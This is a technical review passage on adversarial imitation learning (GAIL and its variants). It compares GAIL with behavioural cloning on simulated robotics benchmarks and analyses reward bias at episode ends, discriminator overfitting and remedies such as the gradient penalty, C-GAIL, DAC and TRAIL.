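Ho and Ermon trained an expert on each task's true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with cloning and with two forms of apprenticeship learning, which train a policy on rewards built from fixed features. GAIL and the apprenticeship methods were allowed the same amount of practice. The table gives mean scores for GAIL, cloning and feature matching, one of the two apprenticeship methods, with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations.

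| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
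| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL stayed above 70% on these five tasks at every dataset size. It matched the expert on Humanoid, where cloning never reached 60%. GAIL also beat cloning at every dataset size on the three textbook problems.

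On Reacher, by contrast, cloning outscored GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 against the expert's −4, while GAIL scored −67, which is worse than a random policy's −43. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and GAIL −8.3, or −5.0 with a larger entropy bonus. A cloned policy's small errors probably compound less on a reaching arm than on a running body, because the arm cannot fall over.

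### What the comparison isolates

Unlike cloning, GAIL practised in the simulator, about as much as the expert had, and used a neural discriminator. Feature matching had the same practice but no neural discriminator, so its results help to separate the two effects. On Hopper with four demonstrations, cloning performed very poorly but feature matching did as well as the expert, so practice was enough to close the gap on that task. On Ant, feature matching did worse than random, so the more flexible reward from GAIL's discriminator must have mattered. Some of GAIL's advantage on bodies that can fall may also come from its always-positive reward, which favours longer runs whether or not the learner is imitating well.

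The scores for the running tasks are averages over 50 runs, apparently of a single trained policy. Only the four smaller tasks have averages over seven trained policies. On Walker, cloning scored 32, 5,947, 1,264 and 1,599 with 4, 11, 18 and 25 demonstrations. Extra data should not lower a clone's score by more than 4,000 points, so chance variation in training probably explains much of that pattern.

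The demonstrations were also subsampled. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) keep only every twentieth state-action pair "to make the tasks harder", following earlier work that includes GAIL's original experiments. This reduces a 1,000-step run to 50 pairs, and four such runs from 4,000 pairs to 200.

Thinning the expert data hurts cloning more than GAIL, because the clone learns only from the 200 remaining pairs. GAIL's discriminator gets the same expert pairs, but they are spread across each run and still show roughly where the expert spends its time, and the learner adds millions of pairs from its own practice. The clone loses less information than the twentyfold cut suggests, because neighbouring steps are much alike. Still, a robotics team with its full recordings would have no reason to discard 95% of them, so the thinned comparison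 understates how well cloning could work for that team.

### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

Spencer and colleagues repeated the behavioural cloning part of the comparison with 25 demonstrations per task and got much better results. Their clones scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d against 5,496. On HalfCheetah the clones slightly outscored the expert. Among the running tasks, they fell furthest short of the expert on Ant, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, with wide variation. These scores are averages over seven random seeds.

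They attribute the improvement to stronger optimisation and different networks. Their clones for these tasks had two layers of 512 units and trained for 20 million steps. Ho and Ermon's had two layers of 100 units and trained until the error on a held-out 30% of the data stopped falling. If the new demonstrations were complete recordings, the newer clones also had up to 20 times as much data, which could explain part of the improvement.

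*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) also reports higher average scores for cloning than for GAIL on four of five tasks, including Hopper (2,830 against 2,579) and HalfCheetah (3,465 against 3,293). GAIL scored higher only on Ant, by 2,087 to 1,937.

Neither of these comparisons included Humanoid, where GAIL's original advantage was largest. In more recent tests by Li, Zhou and Zhang, cloning failed almost completely on Humanoid, though GAIL also fell far short of the expert. Cloning can handle the common running tasks with enough data and a large enough network. The best evidence for GAIL comes from tests with little data and from Humanoid, the most complicated body.

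Spencer and colleagues call the common benchmarks "too easy" because the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, so more data and training drive the error towards zero, leaving little to compound. They suspect that many real tasks are of moderate difficulty, where the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. They show that, under those conditions, a simulator can be used to correct a cloned policy without an adversarial reward.

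Their method, ALICE, runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how often it visits each state. It then retrains the clone, multiplying the error in each recorded state by

(learner's visits to the state) / (expert's visits to the state).

Suppose the corridor robot spends 10% of its time near the edge and the nurse spent 1% of hers there. Each of the nurse's examples near the edge then counts ten times, so more of the policy's limited capacity goes to fitting the states the robot visits often. If the nurse never went near the edge, there are no examples there to reweight. The method's loss is at most Hu(ε + γ), where ε is the reweighted error, γ is the error in the estimated ratio, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert then takes over. The bound grows linearly with the task length H if the other quantities stay fixed.

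GAIL and ALICE have the same requirements, so a fair test of the adversarial reward would compare GAIL with a clone that can also use the simulator. The 2016 experiments did not include such a clone. Spencer and colleagues could not show ALICE's benefit on the standard tasks because plain cloning already did so well on them. They recommend benchmarks in which the learner's policy class is more limited than the expert's, and they would measure progress on a scale from carefully tuned cloning to carefully tuned DAgger, rather than from a random policy to the expert.

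### A moving reward and an overconfident discriminator

GAIL can also fail because its training is unstable. Its reward changes with every discriminator update, but the policy usually relies on a critic, a network that predicts future reward and was trained on earlier versions of the reward. The critic may therefore still rate an action highly after the discriminator has stopped rewarding it.

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. When Orsini and colleagues tried it, the policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because its updates depended on a randomly initialised critic and discriminator. The overall gain was very small on most tasks.

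The discriminator can also overfit. If it has memorised accidental details of a few recordings, such as the exact joint angles at which a run began, it rejects the learner's behaviour even where the expert would have behaved in much the same way. Orsini and colleagues suspect that overfitting also explains why adding expert data to the policy's own training data helped so little, because the discriminator may give the recorded pairs rewards that are too high. On Humanoid, mixing in just one expert pair for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance.

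An overfitted discriminator tends to saturate, with D close to zero on everything the learner does. The original reward, −log(1 − D), is then almost flat, and noise in the policy's gradient estimate easily hides the small remaining differences in reward.

Switching to log D restores the slope but does not make the discriminator's scores informative. Suppose the expert always stands at one point and the learner stands some distance away. A perfect discriminator separates them with equal confidence whether they are one centimetre or one metre apart. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also the same at both distances and drops to zero only when the learner reaches the exact spot, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer.

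### The gradient penalty

A gradient penalty makes the discriminator's score change gradually between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. Each update picks an expert sample x_E and a learner sample x_L and forms a random mixture of them:

x̂ = m x_E + (1 − m) x_L, with m drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

It then adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

w × (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)²,

where ∇D is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, k is the target steepness (usually 0 or 1) and w is the strength of the penalty. Orsini and colleagues apply it to the logit instead of D.

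If the learner is two metres from the expert in their version with k = 1, a strong penalty makes the logit change by about one per metre, for example from 1 at the expert's position to −1 at the learner's. D then falls from 0.73 to 0.27 instead of from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and every step towards the expert earns a higher reward.

However, the gradient penalty stops D from estimating the true ratio of visits. The expert never visits the learner's position, so D should be 0 there, not 0.27. A target of k = 1 also penalises a completely flat discriminator, which is ideal when the learner matches the expert. A target of 0 avoids this but pushes the discriminator towards flatness throughout training. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, a target of 1 did slightly better on most tasks, but 0 did much better on a hammering task with human demonstrations.

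The discriminator's steepness depends on the units of its input. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres makes the same discriminator 100 times less steep. This may be one reason why, on some tasks, the best way to rescale the observations depended strongly on the regulariser.

### Oscillation around the match

Even a discriminator that generalises well can keep the policy swinging back and forth. Suppose an expert in a single state chooses equally among 20 actions, so each has a probability of 0.05. For one of these actions, let δ be the learner's excess probability and d the amount by which D exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that small gradient steps adjust D and the probabilities directly, with no networks in between and no entropy bonus. Close to the match, they follow

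rate of change of d = −0.4d − 2δ

rate of change of δ = 2d.

If the learner chooses the action too often, D falls below 0.5 and the learner starts to choose it less. When its probability gets back to 0.05, D is still below 0.5, so the probability keeps falling and overshoots. With infinitely small steps, each full swing is about half the size of the one before. If both quantities update at the same time in steps larger than 0.1, the swings grow instead.

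Luo and colleagues use control theory to study GAIL with equations of this kind. They define the desired state as one where the policy equals the expert's and D is 0.5 everywhere, and prove that this state is not an equilibrium when GAIL includes an entropy bonus. When D is constant, only the bonus affects the policy, and it pushes the policy towards more random actions. Setting the bonus to zero makes the desired state an equilibrium.

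They describe the result as showing that existing algorithms don't converge to the expert even with unlimited data. This claim is too broad, because the original GAIL experiments mostly used no entropy bonus. A bonus also doesn't by itself explain why training oscillates, because it only shifts the point where training would settle.

To fix this, they add a controller, a correction that pulls the system towards the desired state. For the discriminator, the controller adds −k(D − 0.5) to the rate of change. In the 20-action example with k = 1, this changes −0.4d to −1.4d. Each swing then shrinks by about 90% instead of by half, and the updates can be about three and a half times as large before the swings grow.

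Luo and colleagues prove that, with a second controller on the policy and suitable settings, training converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The proof covers a simplified model with only one step of interaction, where the policy's actions do not affect later states. The policy's controller also needs the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's part, subtracting

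(k/2) × (D − 0.5)²

from the discriminator's objective, averaged over expert and learner data. It has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step model.

The penalty helped in simulation. Luo and colleagues added it to discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), a version of GAIL that reuses old practice data, and trained on five tasks with four demonstrations and five random seeds. With the penalty, training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and the range of oscillation shrank more than threefold on Walker2d and about tenfold on Ant. On all five tasks, the learner's states were less than half as far from the expert's in Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of states would have to move to match the other. When added to the original GAIL on Ant, the penalty raised the mean score from 2,087 to 2,411, level with the expert's 2,408, and cut the standard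 deviation from 187 to 21.

However, the penalty does little to prevent saturation. It cannot exceed k/8, so with k = 1 a discriminator that separates the data perfectly still does best by pushing D to 0 or 1. That changes only when k is above 2. With k = 10, the most confident useful value of D on expert data is about 0.65. Luo and colleagues tried values of k of 0.1, 1 and 10 and generally saw faster, steadier training with all three, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reduced oscillation.

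### Stale practice data

Off-policy methods such as DAC store the learner's past practice in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This reduces the new practice needed, but the buffer mixes data from old policies with data from the current one. Suppose the expert spends half its time on the left of the corridor, while the learner used to spend 10% of its time there and now spends 90%. If half the buffer is old and half is new, the learner is on the left in 50% of the stored data. A discriminator trained on the buffer would detect no mismatch, even though the current policy goes left far too often.

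In practice, the benefit of reusing data outweighed this problem. Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest replay buffers for the discriminator, and on most tasks the policy learned best from a buffer that kept all the data it had collected. Three off-policy algorithms needed far less practice than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies mainly on fresh data.

Data from earlier policies did cause problems for AIRL's discriminator, whose formula includes the current policy's action probability. Using this discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, one of the off-policy methods. The study did not test whether the discriminator recovers a transferable reward, which is its intended purpose.

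### Half a million training runs

Papers on adversarial imitation usually change several things at once, so it is hard to know which change helped. Orsini and colleagues built a single program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five tasks, a simulated body had to run. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with recordings of a human operator. Comparable human data were unavailable for the pen task. Each task had 11 subsampled demonstrations.

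The first experiment used about 12,000 random combinations of settings for each task. The second excluded the clearly bad options and used about 25,000 more. Each setting, such as a particular reward formula, was judged by the 95th percentile of all runs that used it. This is about the result to expect from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings and keeping the best.

The spread of results in the first experiment shows how sensitive the method is. The table gives final performance on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

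| Task (synthetic demonstrations) | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Door | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

At least one combination of options matched the expert on every task, but on Humanoid nine out of ten combinations got no more than 6% of the way from random to expert performance. Removing the bad options raised that figure to 51%. Some of the failures were due to slow learning rather than instability, since combinations that learned slowly also scored badly within a fixed amount of training.

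These percentiles depend on someone being able to tell which run was best, and Orsini and colleagues used the task's true reward to judge that. A team that uses imitation because it has no reward would need another way to choose its settings.

Regularising the discriminator helped mainly on the harder tasks. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, well-tuned agents performed excellently without it. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how steeply its output can change, worked best overall. The gradient penalty did only slightly worse, matching two standard techniques from supervised learning: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. This was surprising because earlier work had called the gradient penalty necessary for off-policy imitation.

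Training the discriminator more slowly also worked as a kind of regularisation. Without an explicit regulariser, the discriminator's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, between 100 and 300 times lower than the policy's. This fits the idea that a discriminator stops being useful to the policy if it learns too quickly.

Rescaling the observations often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, which papers tend to emphasise more. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A discriminator with a single hidden layer was enough on every task, and demonstrations without actions worked almost as well as complete ones.

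### Human demonstrations change the ranking

On the door and hammer tasks, several conclusions changed when the source of the demonstrations changed but the task stayed the same.

| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log(D/(1 − D)) | −log(1 − D) |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Discriminator size | Mattered little, unless very small | Smaller was significantly better |
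| Regularisation | Helped | Helped more |

People are less consistent than trained policies. A person may pause to think and then act, so the same state appears with two quite different actions. The operators also decided when to stop, whereas the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, and some recordings were longer than that. The learner therefore couldn't match the human state distribution exactly, and may have had to make the same movement at a different speed. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why hiding the actions helped.

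They explain the change of reward similarly. The logit reward corresponds to the KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits a state that the expert never visits. The original reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite, so this reward may tolerate mismatches that the learner cannot avoid.

A higher score on the human tasks doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful imitation. The best hammering agent scored 5.55 on a scale where the human demonstrations score 1, so it hammered far better than the recordings, some of which Orsini and colleagues suspect were failures. Two human tasks are too few to establish which settings suit human data in general, but the results give good reason to doubt rankings based only on synthetic demonstrations, including those from all the simulated comparisons in the original GAIL paper and in C-GAIL.

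### A reward formula found by automated search

All the standard reward formulas came from theory. In October 2025, Chirra and colleagues instead searched for one by trial and error, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write candidates. The search began with four existing formulas. In each round, the model received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined or altered them. The search program trained a policy with each candidate, measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the best formulas for the next round. It tested 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders.

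The winner, which they call DAIL, converts the logit x into the reward

r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

where sigmoid(x) is D itself. The formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

| Logit x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| DAIL's reward | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best existing formula.

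Chirra and colleagues then tested DAIL on tasks outside the search, with ten thinned demonstrations each and 16 random seeds. On two other simple video games, DAIL clearly beat all four existing formulas. On five simulated control tasks, its mean score was significantly higher, but its median was slightly below that of the logit reward. DAIL also beat GAIL with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, though that test reused Space Invaders rather than a new task.

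The advantage depended on how the discriminator was regularised. The table gives average scores over the three games, where 1 is the expert.

| Regularisation | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator's output | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |

DAIL won in three of the five cases, and leaving out Space Invaders does not change that count. The search used a gradient penalty throughout, so it may have found a formula that suits discriminators with limited steepness.

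Chirra and colleagues offer an explanation based on the logits they saw in training. Most were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. GAIL gives that behaviour a reward of 0.13, while DAIL gives it almost none. Two simpler S-shaped reward functions, which also stay between 0 and 1 but give higher rewards for low logits, did worse. This supports the explanation and suggests that bounding the reward is not enough.

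The same feature could be a weakness if the discriminator saturates. When the logits drop to −5 or −10, DAIL's reward is even flatter than GAIL's and gives the policy almost no learning signal. The formula also doesn't correspond to a valid divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee. A second search on Space Invaders found very similar formulas, and a search on Breakout ranked DAIL among its top five, so the result was probably not a fluke of one run.

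## Controlled experiments on rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

GAIL can fail even when both networks train smoothly, because the reward may encourage something other than imitation. Researchers have isolated two ways this happens. The reward can favour longer or shorter episodes regardless of what the learner does in them. The discriminator can also identify the expert's recordings by something irrelevant to the task, such as the position of an object that nobody touches.

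### Rewards that pay for long or short episodes

An episode is one attempt at a task. Many episodes end early, for example when a robot reaches its dock or a walking robot falls over. Most programs add up rewards only until that point, which is equivalent to giving every later step a reward of zero. GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), is positive at every step, so ending an episode early reduces the total reward, whereas log D is negative at every step, so ending early increases it.

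Suppose the corridor robot's episode ends when it docks, and γ is 0.99. The robot is five steps from the dock. If it drives like the nurse, with D = 0.83, it earns a reward of 1.79 per step, or about 8.8 in total after discounting. If it loiters outside the dock, where D is 0.25, it earns 0.288 per step, but loitering forever gives a discounted total of 0.288/(1 − 0.99) = 28.8. The total from loitering exceeds the total from docking after 37 steps, which take less than four seconds at ten commands a second.

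Later discriminator updates lower the reward for loitering because the learner now spends far more time in those states than the nurse did. But the discriminator's output, D, would have to fall below about 0.08 before docking became the better choice.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem can remain even with the best possible discriminator. In its example, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal, while the learner goes back from the middle state to the start once before following the same path to the goal.

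The step from start to middle accounts for half the steps in both paths, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final step accounts for half of the expert's path but a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns no reward. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The paper reports the rewards using base-10 logarithms, which does not affect the comparison. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for the first step were below about 2% of the reward for the last step, but it is 63%.

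The log D reward has the opposite effect. Loitering at D = 0.25 now gives a reward of −1.39 per step, or −139 in total, while docking gives a total of −0.9. This suits the task as long as docking is the only way to end the episode, but a collision might end it too. Early in training, when even the robot's best driving looks unlike the nurse's, D might be 0.25 on all five steps to the dock, for a total of −6.8. If D is 0.05 for driving straight into the wall, the robot receives −3.0 once and nothing afterwards, so crashing gives it a higher total reward than docking.

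The logit reward can be positive or negative, but it is also negative in this situation, and the crash still brings a smaller penalty (2.9 against 5.4). Kostrikov and colleagues observed this with AIRL, which uses the logit. Early in training, its discriminator easily separated the learner from the expert, so most rewards were negative and the learner often ended its episodes early.

### How much the bias can do without an expert

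To measure the bias by itself, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state-action pair. The learner received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did, and no information from any demonstration. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the learner still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

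Orsini and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger study. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if the body falls or the hand drops the pen. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when the program treated the end of an episode as worth zero. The advantage disappeared when they corrected this, which suggests that the bias accounted for much of the apparent imitation.

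This weakens some of the original evidence for GAIL, because episodes in Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end early after a fall. But HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so the bias cannot explain GAIL's large lead over cloning there with four demonstrations.

Published GAIL results can also depend on the implementation used. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for the bias with two tiny tasks. In both, the learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to continue in the first and stop in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when continuing was right and did worse than random when stopping was right. A third implementation had the opposite bias.

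### A learned reward for the end of an episode

Kostrikov and colleagues replace the assumed zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, their program moves the robot into an artificial "absorbing" state that it never leaves. An extra input to the networks is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, while all the ordinary inputs are 0 in it. The program adds the state to the expert's recordings as well as the learner's, so the discriminator can judge whether ending the episode is what the expert would have done. The return from the last real step T becomes

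r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_absorbing / (1 − γ).

Calculating this value directly made training much less stable, so they let the critic learn it through its usual updates.

If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, the original reward is 0.69 for each step there. Docking then has a discounted return of 8.8 + 0.99⁵ × 69.3 = 74.7, well above the 28.8 for loitering.

The full method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), combines this correction with an off-policy learning algorithm, TD3, and a gradient penalty. Reusing stored practice reduced the new practice needed by a factor of ten on average.

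A test with a simulated Kuka arm shows how the bias can affect a task that should end quickly. The gripper had to reach a chosen block in as few steps as possible or, in another version, push one block next to another. A person recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and hand controller. With −log(1 − D) and no correction, the arm failed completely, whereas DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. DAC's published pseudocode uses the logit reward, so the different formula may explain some of the improvement. In a separate comparison, Kostrikov and colleagues kept AIRL's discriminator and changed only the treatment of the absorbing state. They report that AIRL also needs the correction to avoid ending episodes early.

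### Tasks that can end in success or failure

All endings lead to the same absorbing state, which is a problem if some of them are failures. In the corridor, a robot that crashes on its first step would earn almost nothing for that step but then 0.69 per step in the absorbing state, for a total of 68.7. That is only 8% less than the 74.7 it would earn by docking. If the robot's driving still looks inexpert, with D = 0.25 on the way to the dock, docking earns 67.3, which is less than crashing.

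*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the learner succeeds. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the learner must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the episode ends when the learner reaches the goal or enters lava. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table gives success rates over three random seeds with 20 episodes each.

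| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

An agent trained with a constant reward solved the Empty task every time without any demonstrations, so a perfect score on that task is not evidence of imitation. On GoToDoor, DAC chose the right door about as often as it would have by guessing at random among four doors.

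The logit did at least as well as every other reward on all five tasks. Jena and colleagues explain this using an idealised discriminator that gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. Each pointless loop then contains a negative reward that cancels the positive one, so finishing always scores higher. If other actions earned 0 instead of −R, as they roughly do under −log(1 − D), looping would score higher than finishing whenever γ exceeded 0.618.

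These results probably overstate how well the logit reward works, because every task in the set rewards finishing quickly. They would not reveal its early tendency to end episodes on a walking robot that has to stay upright. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own on-policy version of DAC, so the comparison does not cover the original off-policy algorithm.

Average episode length is a simple way to detect the bias. In these tests, learners rewarded with −log(1 − D) always ran to the time limit. On GoToDoor, learners rewarded with log D finished sooner than those rewarded with the logit but succeeded less often.

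Even a perfect correction leaves the learner with a hint about the task, because someone chose to end the episode at a fall or a success. The software library imitation therefore stops with an error by default when a user tries to train GAIL on episodes of varying length. Its developers point out that the absorbing state only lets every algorithm exploit the hint equally well. They recommend testing on fixed-length episodes, which most tasks can easily adopt.

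### Irrelevant differences between demonstrations and practice

Fixing the length of episodes does not stop the discriminator from relying on irrelevant features. It is trained to distinguish expert demonstrations from the learner's attempts, and it can use any feature that differs between them. Early in training, the most obvious difference is the learner's clumsy behaviour. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, and the discriminator relies more on other differences. If the learner cannot control those features, no action will raise its reward.

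The feature can also come from data other than camera images. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game, it may have been the size of the actions. *PDM* (2026) traces early saturation in legged robots to a few features that easily separate reference motions from practice.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using camera images. All their tests used simulated versions of two commercial robot arms, the Kinova Jaco and the Sawyer. A person operated the simulated arm to record 100 demonstrations of each task. The discriminator judged single observations and did not need the expert's actions.

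In the simplest task that Żołna and colleagues tested, a Sawyer arm had to lift a red block. Each episode had 200 steps and earned one point for every step at which the task was complete, so the scores below are points out of 200, not success rates. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks, behavioural cloning scored about the same as before, but GAIL's performance collapsed, even in an improved version. They traced this to the discriminator, which had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and could therefore recognise a demonstration whatever the arm was doing.

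Several checks support this explanation. In one, the learner's practice episodes started from block layouts copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the layout to tell the two apart. The improved GAIL then did much better, even though it was still evaluated on new layouts. This is strong evidence because the intervention removed the suspected cue without changing the task.

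They also recorded 25 new demonstrations and withheld them from training. The improved GAIL's discriminator gave scores close to 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 to the new ones, meaning it classified them as the learner's behaviour. A discriminator that had learned to recognise lifting would have scored both sets similarly.

In another test, Żołna and colleagues changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations from light to dark, a change that wear or a replacement part might cause on a real robot. The improved GAIL got worse at lifting, even though its training included random changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation.

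### Making the discriminator unlearn a cue

Making the discriminator less flexible in general is a poor remedy here, because it must still detect the red block's position in the image to give a useful reward, and so it can detect the other blocks' positions too. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser overall in Orsini and colleagues' study, helped slightly in these tests but still failed when the extra blocks were present.

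Task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL) instead shows the discriminator examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. By default these are the first ten frames of each demonstration and each practice episode. The arm has done almost nothing by then, so any visible difference must come from the layout, the lighting or the robot's appearance. Let s_E and s_A be ordinary samples from the expert and the learner, and let ŝ_E and ŝ_A be samples of these early frames. The discriminator maximises

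G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy on ŝ_E and ŝ_A ≥ ½] × G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A),

where G(s_E, s_A) = Σ [log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A))] is the usual GAIL objective. The indicator 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator sorts at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term trains it to sort them wrongly, which makes it forget the cue it was using. Below one half, the term disappears.

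TRAIL also stops a practice episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successful behaviour out of the learner's data, so success remains a reliable sign of the expert. The improved GAIL in these experiments also uses early stopping, so comparing it with TRAIL isolates the effect of the early frames. The table gives approximate best scores in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random distortion of the images.

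| Task | Method | With distortion | Without distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The early frames made little difference on the plain task but a very large difference when the extra blocks were present. In that case, TRAIL also needed the distortion. A likely reason is that the constraint covers only the first ten frames, so the discriminator can still memorise accidental details of later ones.

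Żołna and colleagues also compared the methods on four tasks without deliberately added cues: lifting and stacking with the Sawyer arm, and stacking a banana and inserting a block with the Jaco. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four, while plain GAIL failed. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion. Cloning only partly solved lifting. With the recoloured gripper, TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrations, which is possible because an arm that lifts the block sooner collects more points.

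The method depends on someone choosing examples that contain no information about the task. Frames from a random policy worked about as well as early frames, but performance fell gradually as the number of early frames rose above 20. Neither kind of frame would reveal a difference that appears only later in an episode, such as a demonstrator's habit of pausing before a grasp. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable examples may be hard or impossible to find when the irrelevant differences change over time.

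Camera images don't always cause this problem. Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that matching images is equivalent to matching states if every state produces a different image. With 25 demonstrations, a simulated walker trained with their image-based discriminator scored 5,606, against 5,596 for GAIL with direct access to states and actions. With one demonstration, the scores were 2,506 and 5,674. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator that knows both distributions, so it doesn't rule out memorising a small set of recordings. The scenes also contained no loose objects to memorise.

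### Treating practice as unlabelled data

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, attribute the overfitting to how GAIL labels its training data. GAIL labels everything the learner does as a negative example, even when the learner succeeds. Once some of the learner's attempts are as good as the expert's, the discriminator can tell the two apart only by irrelevant details.

Their alternative is to train the discriminator to recognise success, treating the demonstrations as successes and the practice data as an unlabelled mixture of success and failure. Suppose a fraction η of the practice data is successful. The demonstrations show what the discriminator's loss on successes looks like, so subtracting η times that loss from the loss on all the practice data leaves an estimate for the failures alone. The discriminator minimises

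η E_E[−log D] + max( −β, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E_E[−log(1 − D)] ).

The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by overfitting. The maximum prevents this, apart from a small tolerance β. If the learner matches the expert exactly, the best D is η everywhere.

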